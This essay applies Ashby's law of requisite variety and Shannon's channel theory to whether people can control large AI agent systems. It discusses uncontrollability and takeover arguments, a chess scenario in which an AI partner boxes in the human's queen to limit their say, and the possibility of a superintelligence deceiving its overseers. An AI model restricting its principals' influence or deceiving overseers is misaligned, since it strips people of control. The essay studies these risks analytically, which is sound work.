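# The Law of Requisite Variety and Low-Bandwidth Human Control of Complex Agent Systems

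## Ashby's law and how it is proved

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping outcomes within a target despite disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published it in 1956 in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on the then-new study of control and communication in machines and living things. Loosely, the law says that a regulator can remove no more variety from outcomes than it can supply. Ashby's examples were water-baths, automatic pilots and animals trying to stay alive. The law later spread into management theory, and writers on artificial intelligence now cite it.

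An agent system consists of one or more AI models that act through tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account, and may pass parts of the work on to other models. A person gives the system a goal and a few limits, but sees few of the many decisions it then makes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that "human in the loop" covers several different positions, from setting the goal to inspecting the finished product, and that what the person can see depends on the position. Someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. Agents and their subagents can also work and interact faster than people can follow, which makes oversight harder (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Can the person's limited input still keep the results where the person wants them? If not, does the rest of the regulation have to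 come from other AI systems?

The answer depends partly on what the agents are trying to do. AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. An intent-aligned agent can still misread an instruction or meet a problem for which it has no suitable response. Ashby's law is about the second kind of failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety and goal alignment separately among the four things that anyone in control must have.

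How much Ashby's law proves is disputed. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, concludes from the law that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law to the same kind of system but describes the result as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The proof is short enough to go through in full, and most of the disagreement is about the assumptions it requires.

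### Variety, bits and entropy

Variety, in Ashby's sense, is the number of distinguishable states or moves that something has. A traffic light with three colours has a variety of three. It is often easier to measure variety in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of that number. Two possibilities make one bit, four make two bits, and each further bit doubles the count. Quantities that multiply as plain numbers add when measured in bits. For example, two dials with eight settings each have 64 joint settings, which is three bits plus three bits, or six bits.

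A bare count treats all possibilities alike, although some may hardly ever occur. The engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), supplied a measure that takes probabilities into account. He called it entropy, and for possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When n possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, equal to the variety in bits. The entropy is smaller if some possibilities are more likely than others. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result.

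Channel capacity is the most information, in bits per unit of time, that a person or link can pass on reliably. Shannon's simplest case is a teletype machine with 32 symbols. Each symbol carries five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second.

### The game between D and R

Ashby's water-bath illustrates his remaining terms. The target is the set of acceptable outcomes, here any temperature between 36 and 37°C. A disturbance is anything that would push the temperature away from the target if nobody responded, such as a draught, a splash of cold water or a cold object dropped in. The regulator is whatever chooses the responses. Ashby then asks the reader to set regulation aside and consider two players, D and R, with a table in front of them.

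| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees which row and then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and R wins if it is an a.

With this table R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b every time, or c. So if a third party named the letter and R obeyed, the third party would decide the outcome whatever D did, and Ashby reserves the word "control" for this. If R lost two columns and could only play α, the outcome would be b, a or c depending on D's choice, so D would in effect decide it.

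The table is unusually kind to R. In others the target may be missing from some rows, or from the whole table, and then no skill on R's part will help. Ashby concedes that little of a general nature holds for all tables whatever, and so he narrows the field. He throws out the tables that make R's life too easy, which are those where an outcome occurs more than once in the same column. In such a column R can sometimes sit still while D moves about, and the outcome stays put anyway. Without repeats, every change of row by D calls for a change of column by R if the outcome is to remain the same. His example has nine rows and three columns. Putting column γ first lines up the k's of the first three rows on a diagonal:

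| | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | k | f | f |
| **2** | f | k | e |
| **3** | a | m | k |
| **4** | b | b | b |
| **5** | c | c | q |
| **6** | m | h | h |
| **7** | d | j | d |
| **8** | j | a | p |
| **9** | h | l | n |

Letters do recur along the rows and between columns, which the rule allows. Within any one column all nine are different.

### The proof

Suppose R has no favourite letter and only wants as few different outcomes as possible across D's nine moves. R must choose one reply to each row, and so marks one cell per row.

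In row 1, R marks the k under γ. No column can contain k twice, so to get k again in row 2, R must move to another column, and there is a k under α. In row 3 there is one under β. R has now used the k in all three columns and must accept a new outcome in row 4. Each outcome can cover at most three rows, one per column, so nine rows need at least three outcomes.

The same argument works for a table of any size. Suppose a table has r rows and c columns, and no outcome repeats within a column. Each outcome then occurs at most c times in the table, so it can cover at most c rows. Covering all r rows therefore takes at least r/c different outcomes, rounded up if r/c is not a whole number. This means that the variety of the outcomes is at least D's variety divided by R's.

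The proof shows that R can't get fewer than three different outcomes from any table of this size, but a particular table may not let R get as few as three. In the nine-row table, R can't get fewer than five, because no two of the rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter. Five is also enough, because R can get k in the first three rows, b in row 4, c in row 5, h in rows 6 and 9, and j in rows 7 and 8. R could reach three with a table of the same shape in which k appeared once in each row and each column of the first three rows, b did the same in the next three, and c in the last three.

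Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Write V(D), V(R) and V(O) for the varieties of the disturbances, the regulator's moves and the outcomes, all in bits. Then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

This is the law of requisite variety in its usual form. In the nine-row game, V(D) is 3.17 bits and V(R) is 1.58, so at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes, must remain. The best R can achieve is five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. Each bit of R's variety removes at most one bit of D's, which Ashby put as "only variety can destroy variety." If R has one move, all of D's variety may come through. Two moves can at best halve the number of outcomes, and four can at best quarter it.

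The law states that V(O) is at least V(D) − V(R), so it only limits how much adding responses could help. *What is a Systems Approach?* (Ryan, 2008), an otherwise careful survey, reverses the inequality and prints V(O) as at most V(D) − V(R), which would mean that adding responses always helps.

R also needs less variety when more outcomes are acceptable. If m outcomes are acceptable, R needs at least V(D) − log₂ m bits to keep the result among them. In a nine-row table without repeats, R needs at least nine columns if only one letter is acceptable, but at least five if two are.

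### What the surroundings absorb

The ban on repeats was there to make the proof clean, and real situations break it constantly. Ashby relaxes it a few pages later. Suppose an outcome may occur up to k times in a column. It can then serve up to kc rows instead of c, and the law becomes

V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

The extra term stands for disturbance that never gets through even if R does nothing. One of Ashby's earlier tables shows how large it can be. The table has five rows and four columns, and column γ gives the outcome a in the first four rows and b in the fifth. Here k is 4. R can hold the outcome at a against all five disturbances with only two moves, by playing β when D picks row 5 and γ otherwise.

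An exercise in the same chapter illustrates the point without algebra. A butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two different responses for the three possible guests, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B.

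Careless statements of the law leave out the absorbed part, which Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call "buffering" in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001). They point out that a much-quoted stronger version, in which a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison in a fairly complicated world with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. This counterexample may be a little weaker than it looks, because two actions give one bit per step, but a hundred steps can add up to a hundred bits. A fair comparison would set the bacterium's whole sequence of moves against the whole sequence of disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn are still right about the stronger version. Counting more possible disturbances than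 regulator actions does not prove that the regulator falls short, because buffering may make up the difference.

### The entropy form

The game so far does not account for how often D picks each row. Ashby gives a second proof, using only Shannon's entropies, for the case where D, R and the outcome O all fluctuate over time with certain probabilities. H(O|R) denotes the uncertainty that remains about O when R is known, and the same notation applies to the other pairs.

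The ban on repeats has a counterpart here. With R's move fixed, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R)

The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first, so

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Putting H(O|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger. That side is then the joint entropy of R and O, which never exceeds H(R) + H(O). Hence

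H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O)

and, after moving the terms about,

H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The bracket is largest when H(R|D) is zero, meaning that D's move completely determines R's. The bound is then H(D) − H(R), which is the earlier bound with entropies in place of counts. If the surroundings absorb K bits by themselves, we also subtract K from the right-hand side.

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) notes that the bracketed difference, H(R) − H(R|D), is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, which measures how much one can learn about either by observing the other. A regulator's responses therefore count only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. Suppose a regulator picks among a thousand responses at random, with equal probability. Its H(R) is about ten bits, but knowing D doesn't help predict its response, so H(R|D) is also about ten bits. The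 bracket is then zero, and the responses remove no uncertainty from the outcome. Chin and colleagues make a related distinction between intrinsic variety, which a system could use, and effective variety, which it does use. A boiler that could heat the house in a blizzard, but whose settings never let it run at full power, has enough intrinsic variety but too little effective variety. In their reading, only effective variety counts for Ashby's law.

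### Shannon's Theorem 10 and the regulator as a channel

Shannon had proved a very similar result about telephones and telegraphs eight years earlier. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally frequent, and garbles one digit in a hundred at random. An observer who can see both the input and the output sends the receiver extra information over a separate correction channel. How much information must the observer send for the receiver to correct the errors?

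Correcting the errors, about ten a second, takes more than ten bits a second, because the receiver has to be told which digits are wrong. Shannon measures the information needed as the entropy of the message given the received signal, which he calls the equivocation. Here it is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. By his Theorem 10, a correction channel with that capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and a channel with less capacity cannot.

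In Ashby's comparison of the two results, noise corresponds to disturbance, the correction channel to the regulator, and the message to a constant, since the regulator is trying to "transmit" an unchanging outcome. He writes in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that he had the law before he noticed the kinship. Ryan calls the law a restatement of Theorem 10, while *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* treats it as a generalisation. The two results differ in a way that matters for any practical use. Under Shannon's theorem, too little capacity makes correction impossible, and enough capacity makes it possible with suitable coding. Ashby's law has only the first half, so it does not guarantee that the table will let a regulator with enough moves succeed, as the nine-row game showed.

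From the comparison Ashby concludes that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This follows from the entropy form, in which R removes at most the mutual information between R and D. That mutual information can't exceed what the link carrying information about D to R can transmit. For example, a regulator with a thousand distinct responses, but only an on/off warning lamp to inform it, can remove at most one bit for each reading of the lamp. The link from the regulator to the world sets a similar limit.

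Some of Ashby's exercises give numerical examples of this. In one, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each carrying twenty bits a second, and must defend itself against ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. The nerve carries 2,000 bits a second and the dangers amount to only ten, so the channel has more than enough capacity. In another, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send sixty letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of what complete regulation would take. Even with perfect intelligence he could not regulate completely, because he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, which is only 360,000 bits. A person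 who directs a large agent system by short messages is in a similar position to the general, with one narrow channel in and another out.

Ashby also applies the law in reverse, estimating the size of the disturbances from the amount of control that is enough to handle them. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, for a total of about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep the ship safe, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that need a response can't normally amount to more than about 6.3 bits a second.

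### What kind of claim it is

The law is a theorem. Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device or circuit could overturn it, just as no invention could let three objects form a square. Experiments can only supply the table, by finding which outcome follows when a given disturbance meets a given response, and the rest is done by counting.

*A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) describes the law as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. One reason is the unfriendly table. Another is that a regulator may have the right number of responses but attach them to the wrong disturbances. Heylighen's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, makes it a separate principle that a regulator must also know which action suits which disturbance, as a thermostat links "too cold" to "heat". Swapping the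 thermostat's wires leaves its variety unchanged, and its responses depend on the temperature just as tightly, but it now makes a cold room colder. Measuring variety in bits doesn't capture this difference, or what the regulator is aiming at. In the three-by-three game, an R who secretly prefers b has as much variety as an R who wants a, and will deliver b every time. Intent alignment therefore has to be a separate assumption when the regulators are AI agents.

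In the sharpest published criticism of the law, *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls it "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He argues that people who take it for an empirical truth overlook a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. He allows that it offers one strategy among others.

Calling the law a tautology is a weaker objection than it seems, because Ashby had already conceded that the law owes nothing to experiment. It is true by virtue of its assumptions, as arithmetic is. That is no reason to reject either, but using arithmetic requires checking that the things being added are of a kind that can be added. The law's content lies in a similar check of whether a real case satisfies its assumptions. Ryan says the key assumption is that two disturbances do not count as two if the same response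 can counter both, and that much of the result depends on this way of counting.

Dewhurst's warning about missed options is harder to dismiss. A tortoise's shell protects against a great variety of bites and blows without varying its response. Ashby himself discusses the shell alongside a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry every thrust. The corrected formula covers both, with a large k for the shell and a large V(R) for the fencer. But a designer who knows only the slogan that variety destroys variety will look for varied responses like the fencer's, when passive protection like the shell's might be cheaper and safer.

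Ashby admits that the law is hardly worth stating in small cases. Everybody knows that a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and light needs a camera with twenty settings. He thought the law was useful for very large systems, where intuition fails, and used Hitler's control over Germany as an example. He wrote that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation was "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly called his control total. The subtraction behind this figure is sound, but whether it describes Hitler's actual control depends on how many of the country's disturbances needed their own response, how many would have died away without one, and how much of the regulating other people did for him.

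## The argument that people cannot control richer agent systems

Ashby's figure for Hitler suggests a pessimistic argument about people who direct AI agents. It has four premises:

1. What the agents do disturbs outcomes that people care about.
2. Each distinct behaviour needs a distinct human response.
3. People can take in and send out only a little information, and this capacity hardly grows.
4. A regulator's capacity limits how much it can regulate.

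If all four are true, people control a smaller share of outcomes as agents' behaviour becomes more varied, until they no longer control most outcomes. People could lose control even of agents that are trying to help, because people can't keep up with what the agents do.

Recent work contains parts of this argument. *The CASE Framework* cites practitioners who find that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents, though it concludes that machines should absorb the variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences. Chin and colleagues describe a possible effect of the shortage of variety, in which someone supervising an assembly process that is too complex for them may freeze and so drop out of the process.

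### The general and the dictator

The example of a general in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the argument its strongest numerical form. Each day he receives 576,000 bits of intelligence and dictates 360,000 bits of orders, while the enemy's ten divisions produce 10 million bits of manoeuvre, a million each. If every bit of manoeuvre needs an answer, at least 9.64 million bits a day, over 96 per cent, go unanswered. His orders would cover just over a third of one division's manoeuvre, and he would have to dictate nearly 28 times as fast to match all ten.

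Ashby's remark that Hitler's regulatory power was "just 1 man-power" applies the same reasoning to a country. He added that its truth remained to be tested, and that for the moment its chief virtue was to be exact and uncompromising. The remark covers only regulation, not control in Ashby's sense. A dictator who can regulate only as much as one man could still control far more than that, provided that other people regulate for him and do as he says. The general also has officers, and the usual reply to his problem is that regulation can be done in stages.

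### What 950 agents do in 21 hours

Agent systems can already do far more work than one person can watch. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, so a person who watched for all 21 hours would have had under four seconds for each hour of an agent's work.

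Agent-hours, however, don't measure the number of decisions, let alone variety in bits. An agent may spend an hour waiting for a computation or take hundreds of steps in the same time. The variety of 950 agents also isn't necessarily 950 times that of one. Ashby allows a disturbance to have any number of components, but their entropies add up to the total only if the components are independent. If all 950 agents misread an instruction in the same way, one correction may be enough for all of them, although a shared mistake can also do more harm before anyone notices it.

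The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Naming 20 items out of 3,500 takes about 174 bits. At the general's speed of 500 bits a minute, a person could dictate the list in 21 seconds. Choosing the 20 is far harder than naming them, and the agents did that part, but the hours they spent on it are a poor guide to how much a person must take in or say to decide what happens next.

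### Which behaviours need different responses?

The second premise is false wherever many behaviours are equally acceptable. Suppose that each response to a disturbance is either acceptable or not. A set of responses controls a set of disturbances if it contains at least one acceptable response to every disturbance. The requisite variety of the disturbances is then the size of the smallest set of responses that controls them.

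If people can control a hundred disturbances at all, they may need anywhere from 1 to 100 different responses. They need all 100 only if no response is acceptable for two different disturbances, and the second premise assumes this extreme case. The number also depends on the target. Suppose agents prepare a company's payments, and an error can take a thousand forms. If late payment is acceptable, the company can deal with every error by holding the payment. If every payment must go out correctly the same day, each error may need its own correction.

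Some variation in an agent's behaviour needs no response. If an agent writing a report chooses ten times between two equally good words, it can produce 1,024 different reports. That is ten bits of variety, but a person does not have to regulate any of it if all the reports are acceptable.

The general's 10 million bits shrink in the same way, because they cover everything the enemy might do, however trivial. Suppose he only needs to know which of 1,024 positions each division occupies every hour. That is ten bits an hour per division, or 2,400 bits a day for all ten, less than 1 per cent of what his orders can carry. Ashby asked whether the general could achieve *complete* regulation, and he can't. Whether he could regulate enough to win depends on how many of the enemy's manoeuvres call for different orders.

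Some writers on AI agents include the second premise in the law. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states the law as V(R) ≥ V(E), where E is the environment and R its regulator, and treats it as the condition for complete control. This is the stronger version of the law, which leaves out what the surroundings absorb and how many outcomes are acceptable. *The CASE Framework* is more careful and compares a regulator's responses only with the disturbances "it must absorb". That wording is correct if one excludes disturbances that need no response and counts those that share a response as a single disturbance.

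The second premise does hold for some work, such as the same-day payments. Broad responses like stopping everything or restoring a backup also have limits. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, some of which take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, restoring a backup doesn't recall an email that an agent has already sent. So the pessimist may be right about a particular system, but has to show it by counting the situations that call for different human responses, a number that can stay the same even if the system doubles in size.

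### Are the agents the disturbance?

The first premise casts the agents as D, the player who disturbs, but people usually employ agents to deal with disturbances. In a warehouse, for example, agents that reroute orders in response to late lorries and misread labels are part of the regulator. Their variety can then reduce the disturbance left for the person to handle. Suppose outside events bring 20 bits of disturbance and the agents have 18 bits of response. If the agents respond well, as few as 2 bits may remain for the person. Counting the agents' 18 bits as additional disturbance would instead give a total of up to 38 bits.

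Ashby's definition of D allows both readings. He defined it by what it does, as "that which disturbs", and wrote that in a real system one may have to move the boundary between D and everything else. His example is an electrical machine affected by changes in the mains voltage. If one first counts the voltage as part of the machine, the system doesn't fit his scheme, and one should move the boundary so that the voltage is part of D. He also warned that thinking about the noise differently doesn't remove it.

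Agents, too, are regulators only to the extent that their responses keep outcomes within the target that people have set, whatever they are called. An agent with a different target is a disturbance, and the more skilled it is, the worse the disturbance. An intent-aligned agent that sometimes makes mistakes is partly a regulator and partly a disturbance, because it removes outside disturbances but adds its own errors. The person has to deal with whatever is left. At the general's rates, a person could keep up with 10 million bits of disturbance a day only if the agents left less than 3.6 per cent of it unanswered.

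Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and argue that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a delivery company that loses control of one truck can still deliver the goods with another. Under this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if disruption is severe enough to stop them from setting or achieving their goals.

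*The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers agents that are on the person's side. In its example, an AI plays White at chess against a human and a second AI, who play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner takes all the other turns and can move any piece. If the human tells it to put winning above all else, it may arrange the pieces so that the queen can hardly move, because the human's moves are a risk to the team. The human can still take turns, but they then have little effect on the game.

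The post cites Ashby's law as suggesting fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems. A commenter asked how the law suggests this and how the author saw capability in terms of variety. The commenter guessed that a more capable system meant one with more available moves, with the AI as the disturber and the human as the regulator. The author replied that advanced AIs fill the environment and supply the disturbances, so people need a large enough correction channel to regulate the effects. This reply explains the roles of the AI and the human, but not why a more capable system should have more variety.

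A more capable agent system doesn't necessarily have more variety. At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves. If a program picks one at random, its first move has an entropy of 4.3 bits, while the first move of a far stronger program that always opens the same way has an entropy of zero. Capable agents often have more tools and take more kinds of action, which can add variety, but one has to count that variety rather than infer it from how capable the agents are.

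The chess example is better evidence for a different danger, that the AI reduces the human's variety. A queen in the middle of an open board has up to 27 moves, so with the option to pass, the human has up to 28 choices, or 4.8 bits. If the partner boxes the queen in completely, the human can only pass, which is zero bits. Chin and colleagues describe the military equivalent, a commander with plenty of troops who can't get them to where the attack is.

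The same reader objected that the human in *The Queen's Dilemma* wants both to play and to win, so a partner that shared the human's goals would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to let the human play. If "winning" already included the value of having a say, the human would have nothing to complain about. I see no flaw in this reply if the partner is perfectly aligned, but an AI partner may not be. The reader described that case as a game between three players, in which the human could threaten to play badly unless the partner gave up some control. The partner could then negotiate or shut the queen out, which would hurt its own chances because it would have to play without its queen. How much control the human keeps depends on what the partner wants and what each side can threaten, which can't be determined by counting moves.

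### The limits of human capacity

The third premise is largely right. Measured human information rates are low, and a general cannot dictate 28 times as fast, even in an emergency. More people add capacity, but coordinating them uses up some of the added capacity.

Timing can make the shortage worse than it appears from the total number of bits. Chin and colleagues give the example of a security guard who sees one entrance only every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. They also note that a company that can easily answer one complaint may fail if a thousand arrive at once. A manager who reviews an agent system every Friday may have more than enough capacity for the week's decisions but still be unable to control one that the agents must make within a second on Tuesday.

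How soon the shortage matters depends on how many decisions the agents refer to people. In a favourable case, the agents are honest, recognise every decision they are unsure about and refer it to a human team. If each of 950 agents refers one decision an hour, and a person needs five minutes for each, the team needs 80 people on duty. As the system grows, referrals may exceed what the team can handle, and people then lose control even though the agents support human control. People might prevent this by finding ways to process more information. Referrals might also stay roughly constant if the new work seldom raises questions that need a human answer.

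It is also possible that people need to explain what they want only once, and that the agents can work out the rest. The explanation would take a finite but perhaps very large amount of information. If the agents' concepts are close to human ones, a short description may be enough. In a bad case, the explanation might take about as much information as simulating a human brain, and the agents might have to keep consulting people, or simulations of people, on major decisions. Ashby's law is compatible with all of these futures, and which one occurs depends on how fast referrals grow and how much the agents already understand.

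The fourth premise is the law of requisite variety, adjusted for the variety that the surroundings absorb. But the law limits only the regulation that people carry out themselves. To conclude that people cannot control most outcomes, the pessimist must also assume that nobody and nothing else regulates on people's behalf.

### Arguments that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) uses the law as part of a broader argument that people can't fully control superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than they are. He combines it with the Good Regulator Theorem, Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't control it. He adds that a superintelligence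 would need to create new knowledge to have enough variety to be safe in a nearly unlimited world, and that limiting its creative outputs would take away that variety.

The argument from modelling assumes that the superintelligence is the system being regulated. If it is instead the regulator, people need to know whether it is pursuing their target, which may require much less than a full model of how it thinks. A taxi passenger needs to know where the car is going, but not how the driver's brain works. People would still need some way to tell whether the AI is obeying, and a superintelligence that was deceiving them could make a crude model worthless. Yampolskiy's worry therefore remains serious for AI that may not be aligned.

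His point about creative outputs conflates variety across situations with variety within a single situation. A good regulator gives many different responses across situations, but in Ashby's entropy form of the law, the disturbance and the target fully determine each response. The regulator can therefore have enormous variety and still be completely obedient. It can also succeed under limits that remove 900 of its 1,000 responses, if the remaining 100 include an acceptable one for every disturbance. Whether real limits leave enough responses depends on the case, and the law doesn't show that they can't.

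Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's argument that intelligence tests measure how well someone selects right answers from wrong ones, and that a person's intelligence therefore can't exceed their capacity as a channel. This supports the premise that human capacity is limited, but a superintelligence has the same kind of limit, because it can respond only to the information its own channels carry.

Part of the disagreement is about how safe AI needs to be. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can become safer but never 100 per cent safe, and he doesn't consider that enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Ashby's law rules out perfect regulation in many cases, but it doesn't follow that people will lose most of their control. Yampolskiy himself allows that a system that gives up some capability in return for some control could be very beneficial, with only limited risk.

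He also argues that delegated control is no control at all. His example is a proposal that AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. He objects that this would replace the values of people alive today with those of imagined, improved people. This is a reasonable objection to letting an AI choose the target, but it doesn't apply to Ashby's arrangement, in which the controller chooses the target and the regulator has to obey. Getting a superintelligence to obey may be just as hard, however.

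Another group of writers argues that no method could control AI that maintains itself without people. *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines such AI as any assembly of artificial components that keeps learning and adapting without needing humans or other organic life. Controlling it would require detecting and modeling its effects, comparing them with the desired effects, and correcting the differences. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a forum post, holds that control methods can't do this for most of the effects that interacting components have on their environment. According to this argument, some of the uncorrected effects help the components persist or multiply, and these effects reinforce themselves until they have changed the planet into one where the machines can exist but people can't.

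Like the argument from requisite variety, this one starts from the claim that there are more effects than any controller can correct, and part of the answer is the same. Most effects may be harmless, and one safeguard may stop many harmful ones. A controller can also keep spare capacity and backups, so that small errors cancel out before they build up. But this argument has a step that is missing from the general's arithmetic. Its supporters claim that the effects that escape correction are not a random sample, because those that help the machines persist are the ones that last. If so, a small uncorrected remainder could matter a great deal. Its supporters would still have to show that at least one lethal effect of this kind will escape every safeguard, which doesn't follow from the fact that most effects escape correction.

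## Setting goals: how much a person must say

The pessimistic argument assumes that the person is the regulator, who has to respond to each disturbance. A person who has control in Ashby's sense only sets the target. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* calls this person the controller, C. The regulator, R, obeys C and observes the disturbances, D. C can affect the outcome only through R.

The three-by-three game shows how this works. R needs a reply for every combination of C's target and D's move:

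| | C names a | C names b | C names c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D plays 1** | β | α | γ |
| **D plays 2** | α | γ | β |
| **D plays 3** | γ | β | α |

If C names a, b, a, c, c, a on six successive turns, the outcomes are a, b, a, c, c, a, whatever D plays. R cancels D's influence completely, so C has complete control of the outcome. Ashby concludes that control may depend on regulation, because without R the disturbances would affect the outcome along with C's choices. Regulation doesn't depend on control in the same way, since an R that forced a every time would regulate perfectly with nobody choosing the outcome.

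Naming a target also takes less information than dictating the moves that reach it. To play the game on R's behalf, C would have to specify a reply to each of D's three moves. There are 27 such sets of replies, so specifying one takes 4.8 bits, while naming a letter takes 1.6. The gap grows quickly with the size of the game. With 1,000 possible disturbances and eight responses to each, a full set of instructions takes 3,000 bits, while naming one of eight outcomes takes three. Naming a target is enough only if R already knows the table, meaning which outcome each response to each disturbance produces.

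### The 20-bit exercise

In one exercise, Ashby asks how much information each link must carry for C to have complete control of the outcome. C wants to determine the outcome at 20 bits a second. D produces 5 bits of disturbance a second, but only 2 of them would reach the outcome if R did nothing, because the surroundings absorb the rest.

The link from D to R needs to carry at least 2 bits a second, because R has to cancel the 2 bits a second that would otherwise get through, and it can do so only if it receives information about them. The link from C to R needs at least 20 bits a second, because it carries everything C decides about the outcome. R's link to the system it acts on has to serve both purposes, so it needs at least 22 bits a second.

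Now suppose that a million times as much disturbance would reach the outcome:

| Link | Original exercise (bits a second) | A million times the disturbance (bits a second) |
|---|---|---|
| D to R | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| C to R | 20 | 20 |
| R to the system | 22 | 2,000,020 |

C's requirement stays at 20, and R must do all the extra observing and acting. If C is a person and R is a set of AI agents, the person's message doesn't have to grow as the agents deal with more trouble.

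The figure of 22 assumes that each combination of target and disturbance requires its own move. The three-by-three game has nine combinations, but R needs only three moves, because each move serves a different target depending on what D does. With a table as convenient as that one, R's outgoing link in the original exercise could need as little as 20 bits a second, though C's 20 bits would not change.

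Twenty bits a second is still a lot for a person. Ashby's general manages about eight. But C needs 20 only because C wants to choose a new outcome continually. Someone who sets one goal and keeps it for a month sends a single message, and then the question is how long that message has to be. (The exercise also takes for granted that a sufficiently capable R exists and obeys.)

### The length of a goal

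The description length of a goal is the number of bits in the shortest message that tells the receiver what the sender wants. It depends on what the receiver already knows. If a receiver with knowledge K gives the goal G a probability P(G|K) before any message arrives, an efficient code needs about

L(G|K) = −log₂ P(G|K)

bits to identify it. Suppose a firm sends a parcel by courier in a city with a million addresses. A courier who knows nothing about the firm needs 20 bits to pick out the right one. A courier who knows that the firm has only eight customers, all equally likely, needs three. If half the parcels go to one customer, "the usual place" takes one bit.

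In an answer at the back of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby says that the variety of a pamphlet that takes ten minutes to read belongs to the set of all the pamphlets it might have been, not to the pamphlet itself. Similarly, the information in an instruction depends on what else the person might plausibly have wanted.

Shared knowledge makes common wishes shorter to express and unusual ones longer. If the courier is 99 per cent sure that a parcel is going to the usual place, the sender needs 6.6 bits to say that this one is going elsewhere, plus more to give the address. If the sender forgets to mention the change, the courier will deliver the parcel to the wrong place. People who want something agents don't expect therefore have to say more than others do, and they have more to lose by leaving something out.

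*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how short such messages can be. It considers a group of agents, human or artificial, who must agree about a set of tasks. For each task, every two agents' estimates must differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof constructs tasks in which one agent has private information that the other needs. If it sends fewer than log₂((1 − δ)/ε) bits about a task, the other agent can't estimate the value closely enough. For an ε of 0.001 and a δ of 0.05, the minimum is 9.9 bits per task. One person and one agent would need about 9,900 bits to agree on a thousand such tasks, or 20 minutes of the general's dictation. A million tasks would take him four weeks.

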